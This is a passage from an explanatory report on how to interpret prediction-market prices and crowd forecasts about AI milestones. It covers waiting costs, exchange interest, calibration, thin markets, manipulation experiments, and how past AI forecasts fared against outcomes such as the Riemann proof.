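The distance between the two limits is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^T, which doesn't depend on the true chance. With four years to go and 4% available elsewhere, it is always about 14.5 cents, but the true value's position within the band varies. If the chance is 50%, the band runs from 43 to 57 cents, so the price can be too high or too low by the same amount. If the chance is 5%, the band runs from about 4 to 19 cents, so the contract can sell for almost four times its true value but only slightly below it. If the chance is 95%, the band runs from 81 to 96 cents,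 and the price can be much too low but only slightly too high.

A reader sees the price and wants to know the chance, so the calculation has to run backwards. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the range of beliefs at which a trader will neither buy nor sell. In the notation above:

lowest chance that fits the price = 1 − (1 − price) × (1 + r)^T

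highest chance that fits the price = price × (1 + r)^T

For a four-year contract priced at 10 cents, the estimated chance ranges from below zero to 11.7%. Even a trader certain that the event won't happen would earn more from government debt than from buying No at 90 cents, because the same 90 cents in debt would grow to $1.05, while No would pay only $1. On these assumptions, a price under about 14 cents could reflect either a small chance or none.

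Selling early helps little. After a year, three years of waiting remain, so another trader who thinks the event impossible should pay at most 89 cents for the No share. The first trader makes money only if the buyer pays more than the share is worth to hold.

The band is how far a price can stray before anyone gains by correcting it. Where the price settles inside the band depends on who trades. Page and Clemen show that, if traders' beliefs cluster around a single peak, waiting costs tend to push the price toward 50 cents even without enthusiasts. The more expensive side of a contract ties up more money, so its buyers drop out faster.

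Waiting costs can distort a timeline inferred from contracts with different end dates. After the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz thought Kalshi's P versus NP contracts for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too cheap. Waiting costs could partly explain the 2035 price. If the true chance by 2035 was 80% and a buyer could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract paying no interest would be worth about 58 cents to that buyer. A reader who took 58% as the crowd's forecast would think the crowd expected a much longer wait than it did.

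### When the exchange pays interest

Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024, and Polymarket since September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi's rate was 3.25% and Polymarket's was 4%, according to Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* Both exchanges pay on the current market value of a position. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250, not the original $500.

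If a trader spends the interest on more of the same contract, the number of contracts they hold grows each year by exactly the interest rate, whatever happens to the price. So in the formulas above, (1 + r)^T becomes ((1 + r) ÷ (1 + i))^T, where i is the exchange's interest rate. The table gives the band, in cents, for the same four-year contract with a true chance of 5%.

| Yearly return elsewhere | No interest | 3.25% interest | 4% interest |
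|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.3 to 18.8 | 4.9 to 7.7 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 3.4 to 35.1 | 3.9 to 26.3 | 4.0 to 24.1 |

Interest removes most or all of the problem for a trader who would otherwise hold government debt. But the US stock market has returned about 10% a year over the long run, so a trader who would otherwise own shares still has little reason to correct a price of 20 cents on an event with a 5% chance. Shares are riskier than government debt, so 10% overstates the cost of waiting for cautious people, but probably not for people who bet on AI breakthroughs.

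Maresca tested the effect of interest in simulated markets, because no real contract lasting more than about a year and a half had both opened and settled since the exchanges began paying it. Each market had ten traders, all copies of GPT-5.2 told to tolerate medium or high risk. The true chance of the event was 5% or 95%, and each trader saw 200 random draws at that probability, enough for a fairly good private estimate. Markets settled in either four days or two years, with or without interest, and Maresca ran 100 of each kind.

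Without interest, the final price missed the true chance by an average of 2.0 percentage points in the four-day markets and 2.8 in the two-year markets. The extra error of 0.7 points was far smaller than the roughly 6 points that Maresca's version of Antweiler's earlier model had predicted. Interest removed about 83% of the extra error.

In these simulations, waiting costs barely distorted the price, but they removed most of the money that would have resisted distortions from other sources. Traders in the four-day markets ended with 75% of their wealth in the contracts. In the two-year markets, the share was 17% without interest and 62% with it. The simulations included no enthusiasts and no exciting news partway through. A real AI market has both, and without interest it would have to absorb their effects with less than a quarter as much committed money as a four-day market.

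Real traders may also respond less to interest than simulated ones. Intrade, the exchange Page and Clemen studied, paid a bank rate on balances above $20,000, and its long-dated prices were still biased. Page and Clemen suggest that the best traders wanted more than a bank rate. Someone who expects to make 2% on each trade gives up over 10% by missing five trades.

### How long-dated prices have turned out

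Page and Clemen compared prices with outcomes in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. Events trading at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events trading at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, a pattern called the favorite-longshot bias. The bias was worse in political markets, where events at 20 cents happened 10.9% of the time, and in trades made more than 100 days before settlement.

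A 4% return elsewhere is too small to explain the error. Intrade's markets lasted 205 days on average. For waiting costs alone to keep an event with a 15.3% chance priced at 20 cents for that long, traders would have had to want a return of more than 10% a year. Some may have wanted that much. Page and Clemen tested a rule of buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every contract below it. The rule returned 9.55% on average in the later half of their data, but that profit disappears for a trader who needs 25% a year.

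They also found trades that no profit-seeker should make, such as purchases above 95 cents with more than a year to go, when a 5% savings account would have paid more. They suggest that some of these traders may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. This is worrying for AI contracts, because such traders may be the ones who remain after others leave to earn interest elsewhere.

Newer data allow a correction by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate a calibration slope for each kind of question at each distance from settlement. The slope works on odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance that it doesn't happen:

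corrected odds = (price ÷ (1 − price))^slope

A slope of 1 leaves the price unchanged. A slope above 1 moves the chance away from 50%, and a slope below 1 moves it toward 50%. This version leaves out the second term in Le's full formula, which corrects for prices that are too high or too low overall.

Take a price of 20 cents. The odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Le's average slope for trades a month or more before settlement is 1.32, and 0.25^1.32 is about 0.16. Converting back, 0.16 ÷ 1.16 gives a chance of 14%, close to what Page and Clemen found on a different exchange two decades earlier. The slopes for individual subjects on Kalshi give quite different answers:

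| Subject | Slope, 24–48 hours before | Slope, a month or more before | Chance behind a 20-cent price a month or more before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.21 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 | 21% |

Slopes mostly rise with distance from settlement, as the waiting-cost argument predicts. But waiting costs can't explain the slope of 1.52 in politics a day or two before settlement, because traders give up almost no interest in two days. Le suggests that strong convictions on both sides may keep political prices near 50%. AI timelines also attract strong convictions, so their prices may have the same problem, though nobody has shown this.

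Neither Le nor Page and Clemen measured science or AI questions separately. Le's six subjects exclude them, and technology launches on Polymarket fell into a leftover category that Le did not analyze. Le's slopes also predicted poorly for subjects that were not used to fit the model, as would be the case for AI. The "a month or more" group combines contracts with five weeks to run and contracts with three years. The average slope of 1.32 is still a reasonable first guess for a long-dated AI contract, and the range from 0.96 to 1.74 indicates how wrong it could be.

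The closest thing to a measurement for AI is *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026. Its "Tech" category had about 4,300 contracts and 1% of the money, but the results for that category depended on how purchases were weighted.

The same was true of Polymarket as a whole. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled all the money, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, though the uncertainty range included no loss. When they counted each contract equally, the loss was 6.3 cents. When they combined related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and counted each group equally, the purchases gained 4.1 cents. For a 5-cent contract, these results imply true chances of about 4.0%, 4.7% and 5.2%. Groups with many contracts had the worst returns on long shots,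 so extra caution is warranted with questions that split into many outcomes, such as which range Anthropic's valuation will fall into.

These errors are tiny next to a band in which a 5% chance can sell for 19 cents, partly because the return figures cover only contracts that had settled by March 2026, which excludes most long-dated ones. On some Polymarket events, traders who bet against several outcomes can share one stake across them, which frees up cash. The study found that long shots did no better for their buyers on those events, which is some evidence against the waiting-cost explanation. The same test would give stronger evidence on contracts that run for years.

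A real pricing error can be too small to make betting against it worthwhile. In *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) found that long shots in Polymarket's daily high temperature markets were overpriced by roughly one percentage point two days ahead. Buying No on those long shots won 97.8% of the time but still lost 0.23% after fees.

### Thin markets

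The contract on OpenAI announcing AGI had drawn only about $155 in trades per trader by June 2026. How easily such a small market moves depends on the offers waiting in it. If sellers are offering 100 Yes shares at 12 cents, 100 at 15 and 100 at 25, a buyer with $52 can take all of them, moving the last traded price from 12 to 25 cents without any news.

Manifold sets prices with a formula, so a buyer doesn't need to find a seller. In the simplest case, the site holds a stock of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%, and spending about 106 units of play money on Yes raises it to 55%. With ten times the stock, the same move would take ten times as much play money.

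Trading volume seems to matter most for long-dated questions. In markets lasting at least 90 days, the Asterisk essay found that more trading went with better accuracy on both Kalshi and Polymarket, while shorter markets showed no significant link. Page and Clemen found that volume made no significant difference on Intrade, but they measured only the tilt of prices toward 50 cents and excluded the least active markets. Thinly traded markets could have large errors in both directions without a stronger tilt.

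Kalshi's early COVID-19 contracts, which averaged $8,000 in volume, show how wrong a thinly traded price can be. One would pay out if Germany exceeded 35,000 cases in the last week of December 2021. A week before the Omicron variant hit, it traded at 3%, and it resolved yes. A thinly traded AI contract could underprice a sudden advance in the same way, since few people are checking its price.

### Pushing the price on purpose

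People with a stake in how others see AI might want to move a price, and a thin market makes that cheap. The laboratory evidence on manipulation is mostly reassuring. In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a bonus that depended on the contract's median price. Those traders bid higher, but the others traded against them and the market was as accurate as before.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation could make prices more accurate. A manipulator buys at bad prices, which makes it more profitable to be well informed, so more traders do the research. The model assumes that people can become informed with worthwhile effort. That is probably true for next month's benchmark score, but no amount of research would make a trader confident enough about AGI in 2035 to bet heavily against a manipulator.

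In later laboratory markets, well-funded manipulators who cared only about the price misled people who relied on it. They mainly affected the prices of completed trades, while the standing offers to buy and sell remained informative.

The best field evidence comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* Between December 2023 and April 2024, they ran a randomized experiment on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. They bought Yes in one group and No in another until the price had moved 5 points, and left a third group alone. They skipped any market where this would have cost more than 200 units of play money, then worth $2 in charitable donations.

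The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the first two groups. It shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders therefore pushed prices part of the way back, mostly in the first week and much more slowly after that. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders, more comments, or a matching question on Metaculus that gave traders another forecast to compare. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars had broadly similar results.

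Earlier tests had been more encouraging. When Colin Camerer placed large bets on horses in the 1990s and then cancelled them, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that races happen repeatedly, so bettors probably agree fairly closely about what the odds should be. Traders on Manifold seem to have treated the new price partly as information, which is sensible when other people may know something but also lets a meaningless purchase shift the accepted price.

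AI timelines are a bad case because traders disagree widely about the right price and have seen no similar question settle. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would stay open past the end of 2025 because such distant questions are less typical of other platforms, and they acknowledged that these questions may be easier to manipulate. Their result therefore probably understates how long the effect of manipulation would last in a market on AGI by 2035.

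Random pushes up and down cancel out over many markets, and Manifold's prices were well calibrated overall at the time. Purchases driven by hype would not cancel out, because they tend to go in one direction. Even if no one intends to manipulate the price, an excited post that leads ten people to spend a dollar each on Yes could move a small Manifold market as far as the experimenters did.

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) found that Manifold's crowd was more overoptimistic about users' own futures than about outside events, which include AI questions. The 6,150 markets in which users asked about their own futures, such as "Will I finish my thesis draft by Friday?", resolved yes 4.4 points less often than their final prices implied. The gap for outside events was only 0.9 points. These markets typically ran for about a month, so their final prices are weak evidence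 about the accuracy of a price years before the answer is known.

Traders in those personal markets barely lowered the price toward the rate at which such goals usually succeed, although they did make this adjustment for outside events. A question on whether a laboratory will meet its own announced deadline resembles a personal goal in that the people who know most about progress set the target. Chen and colleagues did not test such questions, but it is worth comparing the price of one with how often the laboratory has met earlier deadlines.

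### Turning a quoted price into a range

Suppose a Kalshi contract on an AI milestone settles in two years. Its displayed price is 20 cents, the highest offer to buy Yes is 18 cents, the lowest offer to sell is 22 cents, and only a few dozen people have traded it.

1. Replace the displayed price with the two best offers, because the displayed one may be a single old trade. Here they are 18 and 22 cents. If there is little money behind them, the market is thin.

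2. Allow for waiting, using the buying offer for the low end and the selling offer for the high end, along with whatever interest the exchange pays. With 3.25% interest and 10% available elsewhere, money tied up for two years has to grow by a factor of (1.10 ÷ 1.0325)^2, or about 1.135. The low end is 1 − 0.82 × 1.135, about 7%, and the high end is 0.22 × 1.135, about 25%. With only 4% available elsewhere, the range would be 17% to 22%, so the choice of return matters a great deal.

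3. If the market is thin, widen the range by 3 or 4 points at each end. This is about how much of a 5-point push survived for a month in Rasooly and Rozzi's markets, which had 27 traders on average. The range is now roughly 3% to 28%. A busy market, or one whose price agrees with a separate forecast on Metaculus, needs less widening.

4. Use the calibration slope to place a best guess inside the range, without applying it to the ends, since they already allow for waiting. Le's average slope of 1.32 turns 20% into 14%. As nobody has measured the slope for AI, the uncorrected 20% is still possible, and the best guess is 14% to 20%.

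A quoted price of 20% therefore implies a probability most likely between 14% and 20%, though it could be as low as 3% or as high as 28% without giving anyone a good reason to trade against the price. If the same contract had two months to run, the second step would widen the range by only about one percentage point at each end.

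## Checking the forecasters' record on AI

The last calculation turned a 20-cent price into a range from 3% to 28%. Which end deserves more weight depends partly on whether past forecasts predicted AI progress that was too fast or too slow. Most of the forecasts that have settled were too slow, a few by decades. This is evidence against the idea that hype inflates AI forecasts, but it is weaker than it seems because the questions that settle first tend to be those where something surprising happened.

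### The first benchmark contests

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher whose group had built a test of competition problems called MATH, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each test had a $5,000 prize pool.

The forecasters did badly in the first results, which Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tail of the crowd's forecasts. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video test, but slower on a test of recognizing images altered to fool the system.

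The MATH result came out on the day the question settled. Had the question settled a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the crowd would have slightly overestimated progress instead of greatly underestimating it. When progress comes in jumps, a single settled question is weak evidence of whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate it.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. But Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026, and AI reached 50.3% in 2022.

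Some crowds learned from the shock. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) found that the forecasts Metaculus users had made a year earlier were close on both MATH and MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, even though they forecast later than Metaculus users and so had more information.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the results of the 38 questions, out of 172, that settled first. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred. QuALITY tests the reading of long texts. AI systems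 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If these four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The outcomes were surely related, since the same improvements in language models drove all of them. If the least likely outcome guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would equal the chance of that one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Even under that assumption, the superforecasters did poorly.

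The same superforecasters and experts expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the forecasters underestimated progress in AI but not in new technology generally.

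Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters could not beat a formula that continued the current trend. The whole group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favors simple formulas. Still, anyone reading a crowd's forecast of a test score should first draw the trend line and ask why the crowd departs from it.

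### A crowd of enthusiasts in 2025

If hype inflates forecasts, the effect should appear among people who follow AI closely and expect a great deal from it. The 2025 AI Digest survey recruited 421 such people, mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task, at lower cost, by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025.

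| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
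| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of this crowd's benchmark forecasts were close, two were too low and one was too high. Two starting values also went out of date almost immediately, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error came from the $4.7 billion starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

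Enthusiasm seems to have misled forecasters about public concern. They expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's main problem to grow fivefold, but it rose by about half. People who think about AI every day may easily overestimate how soon everyone else will do the same. However, the percentages are tiny, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round figure such as 1% or 2%.

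### The expert panel's forecasts

The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters has predicted slower AI progress than the 2025 enthusiasts did. In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the percentages suggest, though the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

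Much the same happened in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert in 2025 expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panelists', but AI had passed it by the end of 2025.

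The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task a model completes 80% of the time. For the longest horizon by the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR's May measurement of the Mythos preview already exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two.

METR's earlier plot showed the horizon doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a horizon of 3.1 hours in early May would grow to about 12 hours by the end of December. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in October that his forecast was on track. Either figure would be well above the panel's medians. At the four-month rate, AI would have passed 8 hours in the fall of 2026, but the panel's median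 dates for that were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

These are projections, and METR has had trouble measuring models this capable. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability, though the results were consistent with the model being roughly on the existing trend. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The size of the panel's error may therefore depend partly on which version of the measure is used to resolve the question.

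Forecasts by people closer to the measurements have also been too low. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and came third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

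### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest recorded miss was on the Riemann hypothesis. In July 2026, the central forecast on Metaculus was that it would be resolved in the 2040s. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved open mathematical problems, including one on a weaker relative of the hypothesis, and by mid-November the forecast had moved to about 2035. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof found with an unreleased Claude model. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, puts the written explanation at over 250,000 pages. Alpöge and Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community has confirmed it, so nobody needs to read all those pages to trust the result.

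A median date of 2035 does not rule out 2026, so the median alone does not show how far off the crowd was. If the crowd thought a proof equally likely to arrive in any month, its July median of 2045 implied about a 1.4% chance of a proof by November 20, and its mid-November median of 2035 implied about a 0.8% chance within the next 40 days. The real forecasts surely had a different shape, but any reasonable shape would still mean the crowd thought a proof in 2026 very unlikely.

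Other forecasters did no better. About a month before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, suggested 2050. Claude's answer, when asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, was 0.05%, far lower than even the slow Metaculus date implied. It included a warning that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. After Claude was shown the outcome, its explanation was that its biggest error had been not treating the question itself as a clue. Mowshowitz's account suggests that people rarely ask about a six-week window for a 150-year-old problem unless something has happened, and a human forecaster could make the same mistake.

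A year earlier, in October 2025, the Manifold market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* stood at 86% for no proof, 8% for a human-AI collaboration, 3% for an AI alone and 3% for humans alone. The 14% total for a proof looks better than Metaculus's forecast of the 2040s, but the market is poor evidence either way. It had 20 traders and 363 units of play money. Its rules void the market if no proof appears, and Manifold then returns everyone's stake, so a trader who correctly bought "No proof" could never have collected a payout. The rules also require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so the November proof has not yet settled the question, and some traders may have been forecasting publication delays.

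A broader question covered the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Only one had been solved when LEAP asked, in 2025, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. The median expert said 60%, but a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was later, at about 2054. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, also on the list, in September 2026.

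One defense of the forecasters is that they misjudged the Riemann hypothesis, which turned out to be easier than anyone thought, and not AI. The price of a dated contract was wrong either way, but the distinction matters for anyone applying the lesson to AGI. Häggström quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who has long warned about advanced AI. Soares granted the point but said that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding much more efficient AI algorithms may be too. That is a reason to widen a forecast for AGI, but it doesn't show how far to move it, since nobody knows which other hard problems are easier than they seem.

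A reader also should not count every theorem as a separate miss. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof alongside several other major results from the same ten days in November. A crowd that underestimated AI's ability in mathematics would have missed all of them for that same reason.

### Stale forecasts

Mowshowitz pointed out that some of the Riemann error came from people who had stopped following the question. A Metaculus forecast stays in the pool until the forecaster changes it.

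The median makes the effect larger. If 60 of 100 forecasters entered 2045 long ago and never came back, while the other 40 have just moved to 2028, the plain median is still 2045. If the site counts each recent forecast twice, the newcomers have 80 votes against 60, and the median drops to 2028. The reported date can stay the same through a run of important news, then move by many years on an uneventful day because a few more people log in and update. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

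New forecasts can also be inaccurate if they rely on outdated information. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. They had not taken into account that a Google model called Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt thinks they may have run out of time.

Readers can check whether a crowd forecast is stale by looking at how many people have forecast since the last major news, and whether their forecasts differ from the older ones. Market prices are less prone to staleness because traders who disagree with an old price can move it by trading, though a thin market can go weeks without a trade.

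Outdated forecasts can't be the main reason the crowd's Riemann forecast was wrong. Tao's forecast of 2050 was new, and he knows the subject as well as anyone, but he was further off than the crowd.

### Why early results favor surprises

A question about whether something will happen before a deadline can settle yes on any day, but it can settle no only when the deadline passes. Take 100 questions on whether some AI milestone will arrive within five years. Suppose the crowd correctly gives each a 30% chance, spread evenly over the months. The share that should have settled yes after a given time is:

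share settled yes = 1 − (1 − chance)^(time elapsed ÷ time allowed)

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether an event will happen within five years, and the crowd correctly gives each a 30% chance. If an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within two years is 1 − 0.7^(2/5), or about 13%. So after two years, about 13 questions have settled yes, none has settled no, and 87 are open. Someone who scores only the settled questions will see that the crowd gave 30% to events that all happened, and will wrongly conclude that its forecasts were far too slow. After five years, about 30 questions have settled yes and 70 no, as the crowd forecast.

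The remedy is to include the questions that are still open and compare the number of yeses with the number the formula predicts. For LEAP's Millennium question, the formula converts a 60% chance over 15 years into about a 6% chance in the first year. The early yes was therefore a surprise, but a much smaller one than the gap between 2040 and 2026 suggests. The experts may have thought later years were likelier than early ones, which would make the first-year chance lower.

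Scoring forecasts early creates a similar bias when they are forecasts of a record, such as the longest time horizon by the end of the year. A record can only go up, so a forecast can prove too low in May, but nobody can know before December 31 that it was too high. Todd scored the forecasters in October 2026, and several of the figures were for the end of that year.

Nobody seems to have measured how much this bias affects the AI record as a whole. It doesn't affect questions that ask for a score on a fixed date and settle then regardless of the outcome. These include Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament's benchmark questions and the 2025 survey. On these questions, crowd forecasts were far too low in 2022. In 2023 Metaculus was about right and Hypermind's results were mixed. The tournament's forecasts for 2024 were too low, and the enthusiasts surveyed in 2025 were close on benchmarks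 but much too low on revenue. These forecasts still underestimated AI, but by a year or two of progress rather than decades, while the longest misses all come from questions that could settle early.

### Where forecasts have been too fast

Prices on AGI by a set year are the clearest evidence that crowds expect too much, but that evidence is weak. The three early-2025 markets described earlier put the chance of AGI, or an announcement of it, that year at up to about one in four, and neither happened. An event with a one in four chance usually doesn't happen, so this does not prove that the prices were too high. The three markets also covered nearly the same question, so they count as a single result. It would take a dozen or more such years to show whether traders overprice AGI.

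Famous individuals have a worse record. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of the 11 public predictions it follows, and 4 of those 5 were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei expected it to write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. The correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. The site deliberately logs the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, so its score doesn't show how well a crowd would do. Todd judges AI company leaders less harshly, finding that their predictions were mostly somewhat too early. Todd suggests that when they said six months, a reader should have expected six to eighteen.

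Some careful forecasters have also allowed for faster AI progress than occurred. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen fairly strong arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

Extrapolating from benchmarks to real work has produced larger errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that models could complete in actual work inside OpenAI and Google with the length that popular extrapolations imply for the same models. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, implied lengths more than 110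 times as long as those measured.

Those ratios look smaller when converted into time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at one doubling every four months. A factor of 110 is a delay of a little over two years. But the conversion works only if task lengths in real work grow as fast as they do on benchmarks, and Naam reports that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October. If so, the delay is growing too. METR's November update is consistent with this. Its staff found none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful, although the same models keep improving quickly on tasks that a computer can mark.

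Forecasters did not simply underestimate AI's progress on tests and overestimate the speed of every change that depends on people and institutions. Their forecasts of AI revenue, which depends on customers, were far too low. Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Most of the important robotics questions are still open, so there is little evidence yet on how accurate those forecasts are.

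Most of these forecasts come from surveys and from sites where nobody trades, so they can't show what happens when people buy contracts hoping to resell them. Metaculus forecasters could underestimate the pace of AI progress even while a Polymarket contract is overpriced.

### Metaculus's moving AGI date

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), Metaculus users' forecast for AGI moved within about five years from some 50 years away to about five years away, counted from 2025. By mid-2026 the median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, so it had barely changed. Even an unchanged date is a small shift toward earlier arrival, because if nothing new is learned and the chance of arrival is the same each year, the median date should move a year later for every year that passes without AGI. AI researchers'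 forecasts have also moved closer. In surveys, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, to 2047.

A forecast that always moves in the same direction seems to react too slowly to news. If its users could foresee that next year's date would be earlier, they should have moved it already. But the same pattern would appear if the news was surprising several times in a row, or if enthusiasm spread gradually through the crowd. Only the arrival of AGI, or a long wait without it, can separate these explanations. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has hardly any settled forecasts to calibrate against.

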